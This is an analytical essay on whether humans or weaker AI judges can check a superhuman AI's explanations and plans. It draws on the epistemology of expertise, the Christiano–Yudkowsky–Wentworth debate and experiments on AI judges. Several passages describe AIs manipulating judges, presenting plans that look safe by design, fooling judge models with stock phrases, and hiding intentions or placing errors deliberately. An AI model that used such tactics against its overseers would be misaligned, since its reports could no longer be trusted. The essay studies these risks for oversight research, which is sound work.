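# Whether Humans Can Check a Superhuman AI's Explanations and Persuasion

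## What would it mean to check an explanation from a smarter mind?

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 1997 described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skill (TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Sotala, Alignment Forum). A superintelligent AI would be most useful when it told people things they could not find out alone, but those are also the things they would have the most trouble knowing whether to believe.

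An explanation here means whatever the AI offers to support an answer, whether evidence, steps of reasoning, or an account of how something works. The judge is the person or weaker AI who must decide whether to accept the answer. Generation means producing a solution, and verification means checking one that someone else has produced. Most hopes of relying on a stronger AI depend on verification being easier than generation. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) calls for psychologists and others to study human judges. It states a modest version of this hope, that a good enough judge could follow an argument they could never have come up with, testing it for consistency and against facts that people can look up.

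### Three things to check

Suppose an AI recommends a new drug for a kidney disease. It says the drug blocks an enzyme that drives scarring, and it cites two trials. A doctor might want to know whether the drug works, whether the enzyme and the trials are good reasons to think so, and whether they are actually why the AI recommended it.

The drug may work even if the stated reasons are worthless. Perhaps the trials tested a different dose, the enzyme plays no part in scarring, and patients improve through a mechanism nobody has found. The drug may also do more harm than good even if the trials were honest and the biology is sound. If it destroys the liver of one patient in two hundred, trials that enrolled only ninety people could easily miss it.

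Even if the drug works and the stated reasons support it, the AI may have reached its recommendation another way. It might have matched the molecule to a statistical pattern in millions of others, then offered the enzyme explanation because doctors accept explanations of that kind. Or its training might have rewarded it for favouring its owner's products. A faithful explanation reports the reasons that actually produced the answer, but it can still be a bad argument. For example, the AI might truthfully report that it relied on a correlation in hospital records that exists only because healthier patients got the drug first. A doctor treating one patient may care only about whether the drug works, but a health service that will take the AI's advice ten thousand times has to care about what produces the advice, because the owner's profit and the patient's health will sooner or later favour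 different drugs.

Understanding a recommendation is different from having good grounds to accept it. DuVall's master's thesis in philosophy, *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* (2026), compares a visitor who has memorised the way to a museum with a taxi driver who can find another way when a road is closed. Similarly, a pharmacologist who understands a drug can say what would probably happen at twice the dose. A patient who can't do this may still be justified in taking the drug if they have good grounds for trusting whoever prescribed it. Anyone can also understand the sentence "this drug halves the death rate" without having any grounds for accepting it.

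The last distinction is between persuasion and manipulation. Persuasion changes a listener's mind with reasons the listener can inspect, as when an AI shows the doctor both trials, including the dropouts. Manipulation bypasses or deceives the listener's judgement. An AI would be manipulating the doctor if it left out a failed trial, or if it chose to raise the matter at the end of a night shift because tired doctors agree more readily. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* points out that a system that learns from human approval may have no notion of truth apart from the answers that people rate highly, so it can mislead them without intending to.

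### Hardwig's layperson

Long before AI, philosophers worked on a version of this problem in the epistemology of expertise, asking when someone may believe a thing on another person's word. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) argues that if a layperson has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe a proposition, then the layperson has good reasons to believe it too, even without having any evidence for it. This holds even if the layperson has never looked into the question, could never acquire the competence to do so, cannot assess the expert's evidence, and would not understand it if the expert explained it. Hardwig used himself as an example, since he believed in relativity though he had been unable to master freshman calculus. Many of his colleagues found his conclusion uncomfortable.

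Hardwig argues that it would be absurd to call second-hand beliefs irrational. A complex culture holds far more knowledge than one person can verify, so its members would become less rational as that knowledge grew. Scientists also depend on second-hand beliefs. Hardwig described a particle physics paper with 99 authors, whose teams examined more than two million photographs to isolate 47 events. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it. Bird and Hills (2024), in *Expert Assertion and Knowledge*, likewise conclude that the division of labour in science means experts must often assert things they know only at second hand.

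Hardwig also claimed that B's reasons are not evidence for p, only evidence that A knows what A is talking about. Critics dispute this, for example in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*. Hardwig's conclusion about objections matters more than this dispute for someone judging an AI. B may raise a doubt, even a devastating one, but only people with A's training can tell whether it is devastating. A rational layperson may therefore have to accept that an objection is bad even though it still looks good.

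People already place something like this trust in machines. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) notes that many people now grant generative AI the kind of authority a clinician has, and a calculator or clock usually doesn't, for work ranging from programming to summarising patient consultations. It is doubtful that Hardwig's argument justifies such trust in a superintelligence. He allowed laypeople to withhold trust when they suspect an expert of bias, lying or covering for colleagues, but observed that such suspicions matter less between experts, who can test each other's arguments and will expose a cheat. A patient's trust in a doctor therefore depends on other doctors being able to check that doctor's arguments. A superintelligence has no human peers, so trust in it would have to depend on other AI systems or on something else.

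### Goldman's novice and two experts

Hardwig later called the layperson's reliance on experts blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thought that conceded too much. He imagined a novice who must choose between two experts who contradict each other, without being able to become an expert first. Much of what the experts say is "esoteric", meaning that the novice cannot tell whether it is true and may not even understand it. The rest is "exoteric", or open to outsiders. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence the novice might still use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the experts' competence (including degrees and licences), signs of interest or bias, and track records.

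In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) discusses the AI version of this problem, in which a layperson must choose between rival AI systems. Bell takes it from the philosopher Rico Hauswald, under the name "subject/2-AI" problem. Bell doubts that present AI systems can testify in the strict sense, since testimony normally requires an intention to communicate, but suggests treating them as if they were human witnesses wherever the two are alike. They are much more alike on some items in Goldman's list than on others.

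Goldman expected a novice to notice when one expert keeps answering objections and the other cannot, even if the novice could not follow their arguments. He warned that speed and polish are poor signs of expertise, because coached witnesses have both. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, goes further, arguing that a well-prepared debater should outshine a genuine expert every time, unless the expert also debates well. DuVall argues that with a language model, answering objections is not even a weak sign of expertise, since the model always has a reply ready, whether or not the reply is true. The novice can then judge only the steps of the argument that can be inspected directly.

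Agreement is subtler, and Goldman used probability to show why. Write H for the hypothesis that the drug works, X for the event that one adviser believes H, and Y for the event that another adviser believes it too. How far the two opinions together should move the novice depends on this product:

$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \neg H)}$$

The left-hand fraction measures how strongly one opinion counts as evidence, and the right-hand fraction measures how much the other adds. Suppose, for illustration, that each adviser endorses 90% of drugs that work and 30% of drugs that don't. A novice who starts at even odds should be 75% confident that a drug works after one adviser endorses it, and 90% confident after two endorse it independently. But if the second adviser simply repeats the first, the right-hand fraction is 1 and the novice should stay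 at 75%, however many others do the same. Goldman's example was a guru with slavish followers.

Agreement among a thousand copies of one AI is even weaker evidence than agreement among a guru's followers, and agreement among different systems that learned from much the same text may not be much stronger. DuVall counts a language model's tendency to match expert consensus in its favour. By Goldman's formula, this match is weak evidence, because a model that absorbed the consensus from its training data would have repeated it whether or not it was true. A superintelligence would also be worth consulting mainly where it disagreed with the consensus.

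Appraisal by other experts offers almost no help in checking an AI's explanations. A language model has no supervised residency or examined thesis that tells people how it works, so experts can vouch for it only by examining its outputs, as DuVall observes. Their appraisal is then just an assessment of its track record. If the AI surpassed the human level, these experts would be novices themselves.

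On interests and biases, Goldman cited a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. A reader who knows nothing of oncology can use that information. A judge may be able to use an AI's ownership in a similar way, since it is public and, as DuVall notes, an owner could alter the training to favour certain messages. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) therefore seems too generous when it lists freedom from social and economic pressure among the attractions of relying on AI systems. Any goals that the training itself instilled are not public, so checking for that kind of bias means checking whether the AI's stated reasons are its real ones.

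An adviser's track record is the best of the available checks. A claim that novices can't check today may become easy to check later. Few people now could work out whether a solar eclipse will be visible from Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there can look up and see. An adviser who keeps getting such things right must know something, and a novice can recognize this without learning any astronomy. The same goes for an AI whose drugs keep curing people. Track records are weaker evidence for claims that never become this easy to check. In Levy's example, new brake pads that work show that a mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing. A further worry with an AI is that its success on questions people can score is a guide to the remaining questions only if it treats both kinds alike.

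Levy's general objection is that applying Goldman's criteria in a live dispute takes the expertise the novice lacks. To know whether climate scientists agree independently or merely defer to each other, a novice has to know how much deference is healthy in their field. He thinks the criteria only help people extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones. He concedes in a footnote that deciding between two rival answers arguably takes less expertise than answering from scratch, which is again the hope that checking an answer is easier than producing one. His objection seems right for contested public questions, but weaker where outcomes are quick and visible.

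Lange proposes a rule: users should weigh an AI's output alongside other reasons instead of letting it replace them, and should suspend deference if the question is outside the area where the system has been validated, the system shows bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has reasons the system plausibly did not consider. This is sensible advice for using a diagnostic program. With a superintelligence, the last two conditions would hardly ever apply, because no human authority would be comparably reliable and the system would already have considered nearly all the reasons a user might have.

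### Christiano's indifferent experts

Goldman's experts may be biased, but he could assume that many experts are trying to get things right. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano dropped that assumption in *Human arguments and AI control*, an essay on the website Arbital. He wanted a usable test of whether an AI's action is good, and considered counting an action as good to the extent that a person would judge it good after hearing a detailed explanation of its advantages, its disadvantages and the alternatives. But the explanations would come from systems whose training selects for compelling explanations and gives no weight to honesty or helpfulness as such. The test works only if people can still tell good actions from bad ones from such explanations.

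Christiano proposed studying this with people. For example, an undergraduate might have to predict the result of a new experiment with help from a group of physicists, or a customer might have to choose a pension with help from finance professionals. The experts care about neither the user nor the truth. The user has little time, and the subject requires background knowledge and unfamiliar abstractions. The user wants to decide nearly as well as the experts would if they cared, and the only tool available is more or less complete control over the experts' incentives. This represents the control that AI designers have over training, which patients don't have over doctors. One simple approach is to ask one expert for a recommendation, ask another to attack it, and reward whichever of them the user finds more persuasive. Later proposals known as debate grew out of this idea. A trial needs only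 some experts, a judge who doesn't know the field and a hard question. Christiano suggested running sessions of two to eight hours and then comparing the judge's answers with the experts'.

Christiano gave several reasons why the problem might be harder with an AI than with a human expert. An AI may be brilliant at a task but unable to explain itself, which would leave even a perfect judge without a good explanation to evaluate. The gap in ability may be larger than the one between a physicist and an undergraduate, and the AI's way of thinking will almost certainly be stranger than the physicist's. Christiano worried more about the strangeness than the size of the gap. Experts with plenty of time are already far ahead of laypeople with little, and he expected that by the time AI systems had a much larger lead than that, human contributions to controlling them would no longer matter. He may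 be right, but this leaves the problem of a human judging a superintelligence unsolved.

His remaining reason is that human experts may "play nice", following the norms of civil argument even when breaking them would win, and many people are bad at deception. An AI under strong pressure to convince might have neither limitation, unless its builders made an extra effort to make it bad at deceiving. So if laypeople did extract the truth from indifferent physicists in an experiment, the result would be encouraging but could be partly due to the physicists' civility, while a failure would be harder to dismiss.

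## Can people check a plan they could not have devised?

The undergraduate in Christiano's experiment only has to pick an answer, but people who rely on a superintelligence may have to decide whether to carry out a plan, such as the design of a machine or a programme of research. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has argued that nobody could safely make that decision about a plan powerful enough to matter. If he is right, people who don't already trust a superintelligence can't use its best ideas.

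### Yudkowsky's argument

The argument comes from *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence will kill everyone. Yudkowsky spread it over several items, which together run roughly as follows:

1. Humanity needs an AI to do something that people cannot already do themselves. Yudkowsky has in mind a "pivotal act", strong enough to stop anybody else from building a dangerous AI.
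2. A plan for such an act works because of facts that the AI knows and people do not. At the very least, the AI knows that these particular actions lead to the result people want.
3. The plan takes effect through the real world, which nobody knows completely, so people would need the AI's facts to foresee what the plan will do.
4. People therefore cannot tell from the plan whether its consequences will be good.
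5. An AI that understands its own situation can choose what it shows people for the effect on them, so a plan that looks safe may look that way by design.
6. So no plan is both powerful enough to do the job and checkable by people before they use it.

Engineers normally learn from plans that fail. Yudkowsky thinks the first serious failure with a dangerous AI would leave nobody alive to try again, so people's check of a plan has to work before they carry it out. He adds that people could not guarantee they had foreseen every effect of a plan even if it came from a hostile human no smarter than they are.

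Yudkowsky's example of a design that relies on unknown facts is an air conditioner shown to people in the thirteenth century. Even with the correct design, they would not understand why the air comes out cold. The machine compresses a vapour, which heats up, and releases the heat outdoors until the vapour turns to liquid. The liquid then evaporates indoors and absorbs heat from the room. A medieval smith could check every pipe against the drawing without learning anything about temperature. Yudkowsky used the example to argue that human minds are insecure, because people understand them about as poorly as medieval people understood heat. The example applies equally well to physical plans.

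The example leaves out that people could switch the machine on. Given a source of power, they would know within an hour that it cools a room, even if they didn't know why. They could also learn the missing facts separately, since a hand pump grows hot when it compresses air and wet skin feels cold in the wind. But a trial only tests for the effects someone thinks to look for. From the 1930s manufacturers filled many cooling machines with chlorofluorocarbons. Chemists did not work out until 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer, although by then millions of households had used the machines every summer and engineers understood the cooling cycle well.

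Another idea of Yudkowsky's, Vingean uncertainty, often comes up alongside this argument. He named it after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who held that authors can't write convincing characters much smarter than themselves. An amateur who plays chess against a top program can't predict its moves, because if she could, she would play as well as it does. She can still be almost certain that it will win, because she knows how strong it is and what it is trying to achieve. With a superintelligence whose goals she didn't know, she could predict only that it would achieve them.

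Vingean uncertainty is about predicting moves in advance, though, and people check a move after they have seen it. They may still be able to judge the option an AI picks even if they couldn't have foreseen it. An amateur who would never have found a forced checkmate in three moves can play through the possible replies and confirm that it works. She cannot do the same for a quiet pawn move whose benefit appears thirty moves later. Whether people can check an AI's plan depends on whether it is more like the checkmate or the pawn move.

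The step from the third premise to the fourth is the weakest in the argument. People would need the facts the AI has to foresee *everything* a plan does, but they rarely demand that much before accepting one. Hospital managers buy a scanner on evidence that it produces good images and doesn't injure patients, even though they couldn't use physics to work out what images it will produce. The fifth premise makes the step stronger, though, because a judge who checks for a few known dangers is easier to fool if the planner knows which dangers the judge checks for.

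### Christiano's reply

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano called the claim that humans couldn't verify such plans probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He thought it fit badly with experience in research and development, where checking work is much easier than producing it in virtually every domain. He stated most of his disagreements without argument, but elsewhere he has appealed to everyday cases. Reviewing a paper takes less work than writing it, and investigators often catch a fraud with a fraction of the effort that went into committing it.

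He also rejects the first premise. He thinks no single act has to be pivotal, because AI systems could lower the danger in many smaller ways, such as by advancing safety research or convincingly demonstrating what an unsafe AI can do. He expects early powerful systems to carry out impressive projects by combining skills learned on small tasks with quick feedback, and to work in large collaborations that at first include many people. A judge would then review a long series of modest contributions, each relying on only a few unfamiliar facts, and could test each one before accepting the next.

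This is a good reply while AI is only moderately ahead of people. But Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that AI systems will ultimately be wildly superhuman and that, if current progress continues, there will be little time between weak systems and very strong ones. Once AI's contributions are no longer modest, his case depends on the general claim about verification.

That claim combines at least two ideas, which *The Future of Facts* (2026) separates in a study of language models. The factual one is that picking a name from a list is easier than remembering it. The computational one is that, for many problems, checking a solution takes far less work than finding one. Only the computational one could let people check a superhuman discovery, because the judge has never known the answer and so can't recognise it.

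### Problems that are easy to check by definition

Computer scientists have an exact version of the computational claim. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. NP is the class of problems where every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. In symbols, a problem *L* is in NP if there is a polynomial-time checker *V* and a polynomial *p* such that

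$$x \in L \iff \text{there is a } c \text{ with } |c| \le p(|x|) \text{ and } V(x,c)=1$$

where *x* is the question and *c* is the certificate. Most computer scientists believe that NP contains problems outside P, so that some answers are easy to check but hard to find.

Suppose a solver claims that 8051 has a factor between 2 and 90 and offers 83 × 97 = 8051 as the certificate. The judge can check this by multiplying 83 by 100 to get 8300, then subtracting 83 × 3 = 249, which leaves 8051. Someone without the certificate who tries the primes in order needs 23 divisions to reach 83. A cleverer solver might notice that 8051 is 90² − 7², which is (90 − 7)(90 + 7), and find the factors immediately. The judge does the same multiplication either way, and doesn't need to know how the solver found the factors or whether the solver is honest. For a well-chosen 600-digit number, a computer can still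 do the multiplication in a fraction of a second, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer find the factors in a practical amount of time.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks that people draw the wrong lesson from such cases. NP is defined as the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify, so examples from it can't show that verification is generally easier than generation. His counterexample is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Anybody can write a program that stops, such as one line that prints "hello", but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly report, for every possible program, whether it stops. For example, a short program could search for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture and stop only if it finds one. Determining whether that program stops would settle the conjecture.

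Christiano replied that a pile of sand can also be easier to make than to check. Anyone can make a pile more than six inches tall by making one of twelve inches. But to check a pile of 6.0000001 inches, a judge needs very precise instruments and perhaps a more exact definition of "tall". In practice the judge would ask for a taller pile. Likewise, a customer who asked for a program that stops, and received one that searches for counterexamples to a conjecture, can send it back. The judge doesn't have to be able to check everything, as long as they can reject whatever is unclear.

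This answers the halting example, but if the most powerful plans rely on facts that people lack, a careful judge will send those plans back most often. An AI might be able to rewrite them clearly, as a good mathematician can often simplify a proof, or the clear versions might all be weaker. Yudkowsky in effect concludes that a careful judge would approve no plan that is powerful enough, and complexity theory does not settle whether he is right.

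Wentworth also objected that rejecting unclear plans gives no protection against a plan that looks clear and isn't. Christiano answered that someone else could then point out the trick. Security holes in software are hard to find because an attacker can hide one in a single place while the defender has to search everywhere, but a hole is usually easy to confirm once someone has found it. He had looked at entries to the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaves, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone showed it to them. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice the cases where this doesn't work, so not having seen any proves little. Christiano suggested looking at cases where the truth eventually comes out. For example, if Alice says a program has a security hole and nobody can follow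 her reasoning, she can prove it by breaking into the system.

Another participant pointed out that fixing every reported hole doesn't show that none are left. An attack serves as a certificate, in the sense used to define NP, that a program has a hole, but there is generally no short certificate that it has none. Christiano seems right about software, where Alice can attack a test copy without harming anyone. Her method fails for a plan whose flaw would appear only in a disaster, because she could prove the flaw exists only by letting the disaster happen.

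### The flaws in a refrigerator

Wentworth returned to the dispute in 2024 with *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, where he traced most of his disagreements with Christiano to how easy they each think checking is. He gave the example of things he had bought for his house, such as his keyboard, desk and refrigerator. If he researched any of them in depth, he said, he would usually find flaws he hadn't noticed and would gladly have paid to fix. Buyers who don't notice a flaw don't pay to avoid it, so manufacturers have little reason to remove it. He expects alignment work that people delegate to AI to have hidden flaws for the same reason.

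One of his examples is also an air conditioner, a portable model with a single hose, which he and Christiano had argued about at length. It blows some of the room's air outdoors, so warm air leaks into the house to replace it and undoes part of the cooling. A buyer who holds a hand in front of the vent feels cold air and is satisfied. Unlike people in the thirteenth century, this buyer could look up the physics, but may never think to ask where the replacement air comes from.

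Omissions may also be especially hard to catch in reasoning. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested people and AI models on chains of reasoning that contained deliberate errors, and both had more trouble spotting a missing premise than a contradiction or an invented fact.

Several readers objected that Wentworth had shown only that checking isn't easy, when the claim in dispute was that checking is easier than producing. It is far easier to find out whether a chair is comfortable than to build one, and a refrigerator with hidden flaws is still better than anything its owner could make. His evidence about household goods is also thin, since it consists mostly of his own impressions. One reader, by contrast, reported that his research into popular products mostly turned up clever features he hadn't known about.

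Wentworth's best answer, given in the comments, was that if survival depends on even one property of an AI that people can't verify, it doesn't matter how many other properties they can. His candidates included whether the system deceives people strategically, whether it builds another AI, and whether it applies ideas such as "human" and "dead" to new cases as people would. This seems right. Buyers of household appliances do well if checking works on average, because they can live with a dozen mediocre ones, but the judge of a superintelligence has to catch the one flaw that matters. The readers' point also has less force the more the AI's abilities exceed the judge's. If checking is easier than producing, a judge can supervise someone more capable, but that doesn't establish how much more capable.

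### What kind of check a claim allows

Suppose an AI has designed a drug that causes cancer in one user in fifty, always ten years after the first dose, and says the drug is harmless. The liver damage in the earlier example was rare, so a larger trial would have caught it. But a two-year trial would miss this cancer however many people took part. If 10,000 people took the drug, 200 would eventually develop cancer, but none during the trial. Researchers could look for early warning signs in blood samples or in short-lived animals, but they would need a theory that connects those signs to the cancer. If only the AI has that theory, they would still have to trust the AI.

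How well people can check a claim depends partly on how they decide to act on it. For example, no calculation can show that a drug is harmless, because the claim covers every kind of harm at every later time, but waiting can settle the question. If a few thousand volunteers take the drug and everyone else waits ten years, a harmful drug does serious but limited damage. If a government instead puts the drug in the water supply next month, people can check the claim only after it is too late to prevent widespread harm.

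A plan often contains very different kinds of claims. Suppose an AI proposes to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere.

| How people can check the claim | A claim in the plan | What they still don't know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By certificate | Ninety aircraft are enough, as this flight schedule shows | Whether the schedule's assumptions about repairs and weather are right |
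| By safe trial | The nozzles produce particles of the right size | Whether billions of particles behave like the few in the trial |
| Only after irreversible use | The monsoon will not fail | Nearly everything, until the rains come or don't |
| Only by contested values | A cooler planet is worth a higher risk of drought in some countries | Whose losses should count, and for how much |

The plan is only as checkable as its least checkable essential claim, so a flawless flight schedule alone would not justify approving the spraying. Even using the result doesn't always show whether each part was sound. Wentworth describes an expensive one-off product that works only if all hundred workers do their parts correctly. If it fails, a worker who built one component may never find out whether that component caused the failure.

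Plans are also hard to check when people can't specify the values they should serve. Wentworth says he could not check even a mathematical proof that a particular refrigerator best served his long-term values, because he doesn't understand those values well enough to tell whether the proof assumes the right ones. A commenter observed that more computing power would not help, since nobody has specified the problem. Formal proofs, the strongest kind of certificate, have the same limit. A customer who hires a contractor to write code could ask for a proof that it does what she wants, but Wentworth thinks that stating exactly what she wants would often take as much work as writing the code herself.

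Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for plans whose essential claims fall in the third row. Christiano mostly hopes that people can avoid such plans by choosing ones that proceed through small, reversible steps. This is logically possible, and people might reasonably choose a slower plan they can test over a faster one they can't. They would find it harder to insist on testing if competitors were willing to skip it.

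### What happens when the generator gets stronger

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how checking changes as the gap in ability between the AI model that solves a problem and the one that judges the solution grows. In the study, 14 open models and OpenAI's GPT-4o solved problems with known answers from 12 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then judged one another's solutions. The judge saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer, wrote out its own reasoning, and then judged the solution correct or incorrect.

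Stronger generators made errors that were harder to catch. In mathematics, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, so the strong models' errors weren't harder to catch merely because they came from harder problems. Zhou and colleagues read the solutions and found that weak models often contradicted themselves, which gave the judge something to notice. Strong models that made an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, reasoned consistently from it to a wrong answer.

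A judge can catch a smaller share of a stronger model's errors and still miss fewer errors overall, because the stronger model makes fewer. Suppose the weaker model is wrong on 50 problems out of 100 and the stronger one on 10. At those detection rates, the judge would miss 16 of the weaker model's errors and about 8 of the stronger model's. The user is better off with the stronger model, even though each of its errors is more than twice as likely to go unnoticed. But this holds only for honest mistakes. If a model were choosing where to make errors, its low error rate elsewhere would just make people trust it more.

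Making the judge more capable had limited benefit. On hard mathematics problems, the judges' accuracy levelled off at about 65%, where guessing would give 50%. When the generator was strong, GPT-4o was hardly more useful as a judge than a 7-billion-parameter model. The judges also tended to work out their own answer and compare it with the one they were checking, so they rejected correct solutions when their own answer was wrong. Judges that work this way get no benefit from verification being easier than generation, because they have to solve the problem themselves.

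*Hard2Verify* (2025) found a similar pattern on problems from recent olympiad-level mathematics competitions, where the judge had to assess each step of a solution. All three judges it examined closely found errors by Claude Sonnet 4 easier to catch than errors by GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sonnet, the weakest of these three models, could not identify the errors of the other two. Newer models have since overtaken all of these, but the pattern could well persist because it concerns the gap in ability between generator and judge.

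*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments with answers that, unlike those from the generators above, targeted the judge's weaknesses. A single symbol or a stock phrase for opening a solution made Llama-3-70B accept wrong answers 80.6% of the time on average. The figure for OpenAI's o1 was 6.0%, but larger judges were not reliably safer. These tricks would not fool a person, but they are small-scale examples of the answers Yudkowsky's fifth premise describes, which win approval because of how they affect the judge.

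### Checking AI-written alignment research

The dispute matters most for alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In 2022 Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, proposed that people could aim for a "minimal viable product", an AI aligned well enough to help align more capable ones, instead of solving the whole problem themselves. The plan relies on people being able to judge the AI's research.

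Wentworth objected that evaluation isn't easier than generation when the main problem is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. Christiano answered that this varies between fields. In mathematics, physics and computer science, people can recognise good work that they could never have produced, and he put alignment somewhere in the middle. Wentworth suggested that checking is easy in fields with precise, robust definitions, which alignment lacks for its central concepts. Christiano replied that people can also recognise a good definition much more easily than they can come up with one. They may both be right, in which case alignment work would become easier to check as the field matured. However, the AI might have to do much of the work needed to develop the field while that work was still hard to check.

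In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a measured score improved. In normal science, they check whether a hypothesis fits the data and predicts new results, or whether the mathematics is right. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they can only think and argue, and they often still disagree. Alignment research includes all three. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the experimental parts and worries most about the conceptual ones, such as identifying new ways an AI could be dangerous or judging whether a body of evidence shows that a system is safe.

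AI can already do well at research where a score determines which method is best. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had teams of agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods that reduce ten known faults, including deception and flattery. Experienced researchers had submitted ideas for seven of the faults, and on all seven the best AI method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison favours the AI, since the people could not revise their ideas and the AI's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues kept the test questions from the agents, had a separate model inspect the agents' code, and held back one benchmark to see whether the improvements carried over. Methods that an agent had tuned on only one benchmark did not carry over, as Goodhart's law would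 suggest. Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly because benchmarks could measure whether a fix worked, and set aside research that only human judgement can assess.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), argues that AI-written research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe even if no AI is trying to sabotage it. If developers train agents on human approval, the errors that survive are the ones human reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would make, which reviewers haven't learned to look for. In one example, an agent names the file for an honesty test in a way that reveals to the model that it is being tested. Researchers in other sciences can recover from bad judgements by trying again, but developers who wrongly conclude that a system is safe may deploy it before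 anyone finds the error.

They also worry about how people combine results that are individually sound. Suppose that ten papers each double the odds that a new system is honest, and that the reader starts at even odds. If the papers are independent, the odds rise to 1024 to 1, and the chance that the system is dishonest falls to about one in a thousand. But suppose that all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and that after reading them the reader still sees a one-in-five chance that the theory is wrong and the papers are not evidence either way. The chance of dishonesty is then about one in ten, a hundred times higher, even though no paper contains a mistake. This is the same problem as Goldman's guru. Adding more AI reviewers does little to solve it. According to *Checking the Checkers*, nine frontier models acting as judges make such similar errors that together they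 are worth only about two independent votes.

The alternative is to judge the AI that did the research instead of the research itself. Carlsmith compares this to a detective who believes a suspect's long and consistent alibi, partly because the suspect doesn't seem capable of inventing it. A superintelligence could easily invent one, so the detective would need other evidence about whether it was lying. For less extreme cases, developers could train an AI on problems they can check, then test it on somewhat harder ones they can also check. If it stays reliable, they have some reason to trust it on still harder problems that they can't check.

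Yudkowsky challenged this kind of inference in an exchange with Joshua Clymer, a safety researcher who had proposed a way to hand alignment research over to AI. He asked how people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could get to an AI that they can justifiably trust to report good ones. He imagined a foundation that runs an essay contest on its own mistakes about AI risk, and whose judges always give the prize to whoever tells them that the risk is even smaller than they thought. An AI trained on those prizes would learn to reassure the judges. Clymer's answer was to train AI agents to copy how people improve their views over time, and to check whether the agents respond to new evidence as sensibly as the most reasonable humans do. If they do, and they aren't hiding bad intentions, he expects their conclusions after long reflection to be about as good as the ones people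 would have reached.

Clymer's answer is better than training an AI to repeat what people currently believe, and it gives reviewers an easier task than judging the final theory. But reviewers would still have to recognise good reasoning on the same conceptual questions on which human experts disagree, and the condition about hidden intentions is among the hardest things to check. Bowkis and colleagues make a related objection to all such methods. If nobody can evaluate performance on a task, nobody can directly measure whether good performance carries over to it.

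They and Carlsmith both suggest experiments that would at least show the limits of the methods. For example, developers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to arrive at them. Carlsmith doubts that a crowd of average online workers could evaluate new string theory, even if they divided the task into small pieces and heard AI systems debate it. He suspects that string theorists might be just as unable to judge superhuman work in their own field. He is somewhat reassured that the research needed at first is only at the level of the best human experts, which people have some practice in judging.

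## Are there explanations no human could understand?

Carlsmith's string theorists might fail to judge a superhuman result because the AI explained it badly, or because no explanation would have worked. If the AI explained it badly, a better explanation might help. If no explanation would have worked, people would have to accept or reject the AI's most advanced ideas on grounds other than understanding them, unless they could make themselves smarter.

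### Yampolskiy's impossibility claims

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy says he thinks certain decisions of an intelligent system can never be explained in a way that is both 100% accurate and comprehensible. He calls this unexplainability. He uses "incomprehensibility" to mean that, for certain decisions, no human could completely understand any 100% accurate explanation. He grants that people can fully understand simple systems, such as a program that plays tic-tac-toe.

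His main example is an AI that approves or rejects mortgages using a hundred facts about each applicant. It could explain a rejection by listing every fact and every weight in its neural network, but that would be a copy of the system, and the applicant would learn nothing from it. Or it could mention only the one or two facts that counted most. The applicant could understand that explanation, but it would be inaccurate, because the other facts also contributed and the AI might have decided differently without them.

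How much an incomplete explanation matters depends on the applicant. Suppose the AI adds up a score and rejects anyone below zero. One applicant's debts contribute −40 and her missed payments −25, and the other 98 facts together could add at most 10 points. Her debts and missed payments are enough to reject her, so she loses nothing by not hearing the rest. For another applicant, the two largest contributions are −3 and −2, while the other 98 facts add up to −20 in tiny amounts. If he heard only about the top two, he might fix both and still be rejected. An explanation limited to the top two facts would mislead only the second applicant, though Yampolskiy treats every incomplete explanation as inaccurate. A short, honest explanation for him would need one idea that covers all the tiny amounts, such as "he lives beyond his means", and there may be no such idea.

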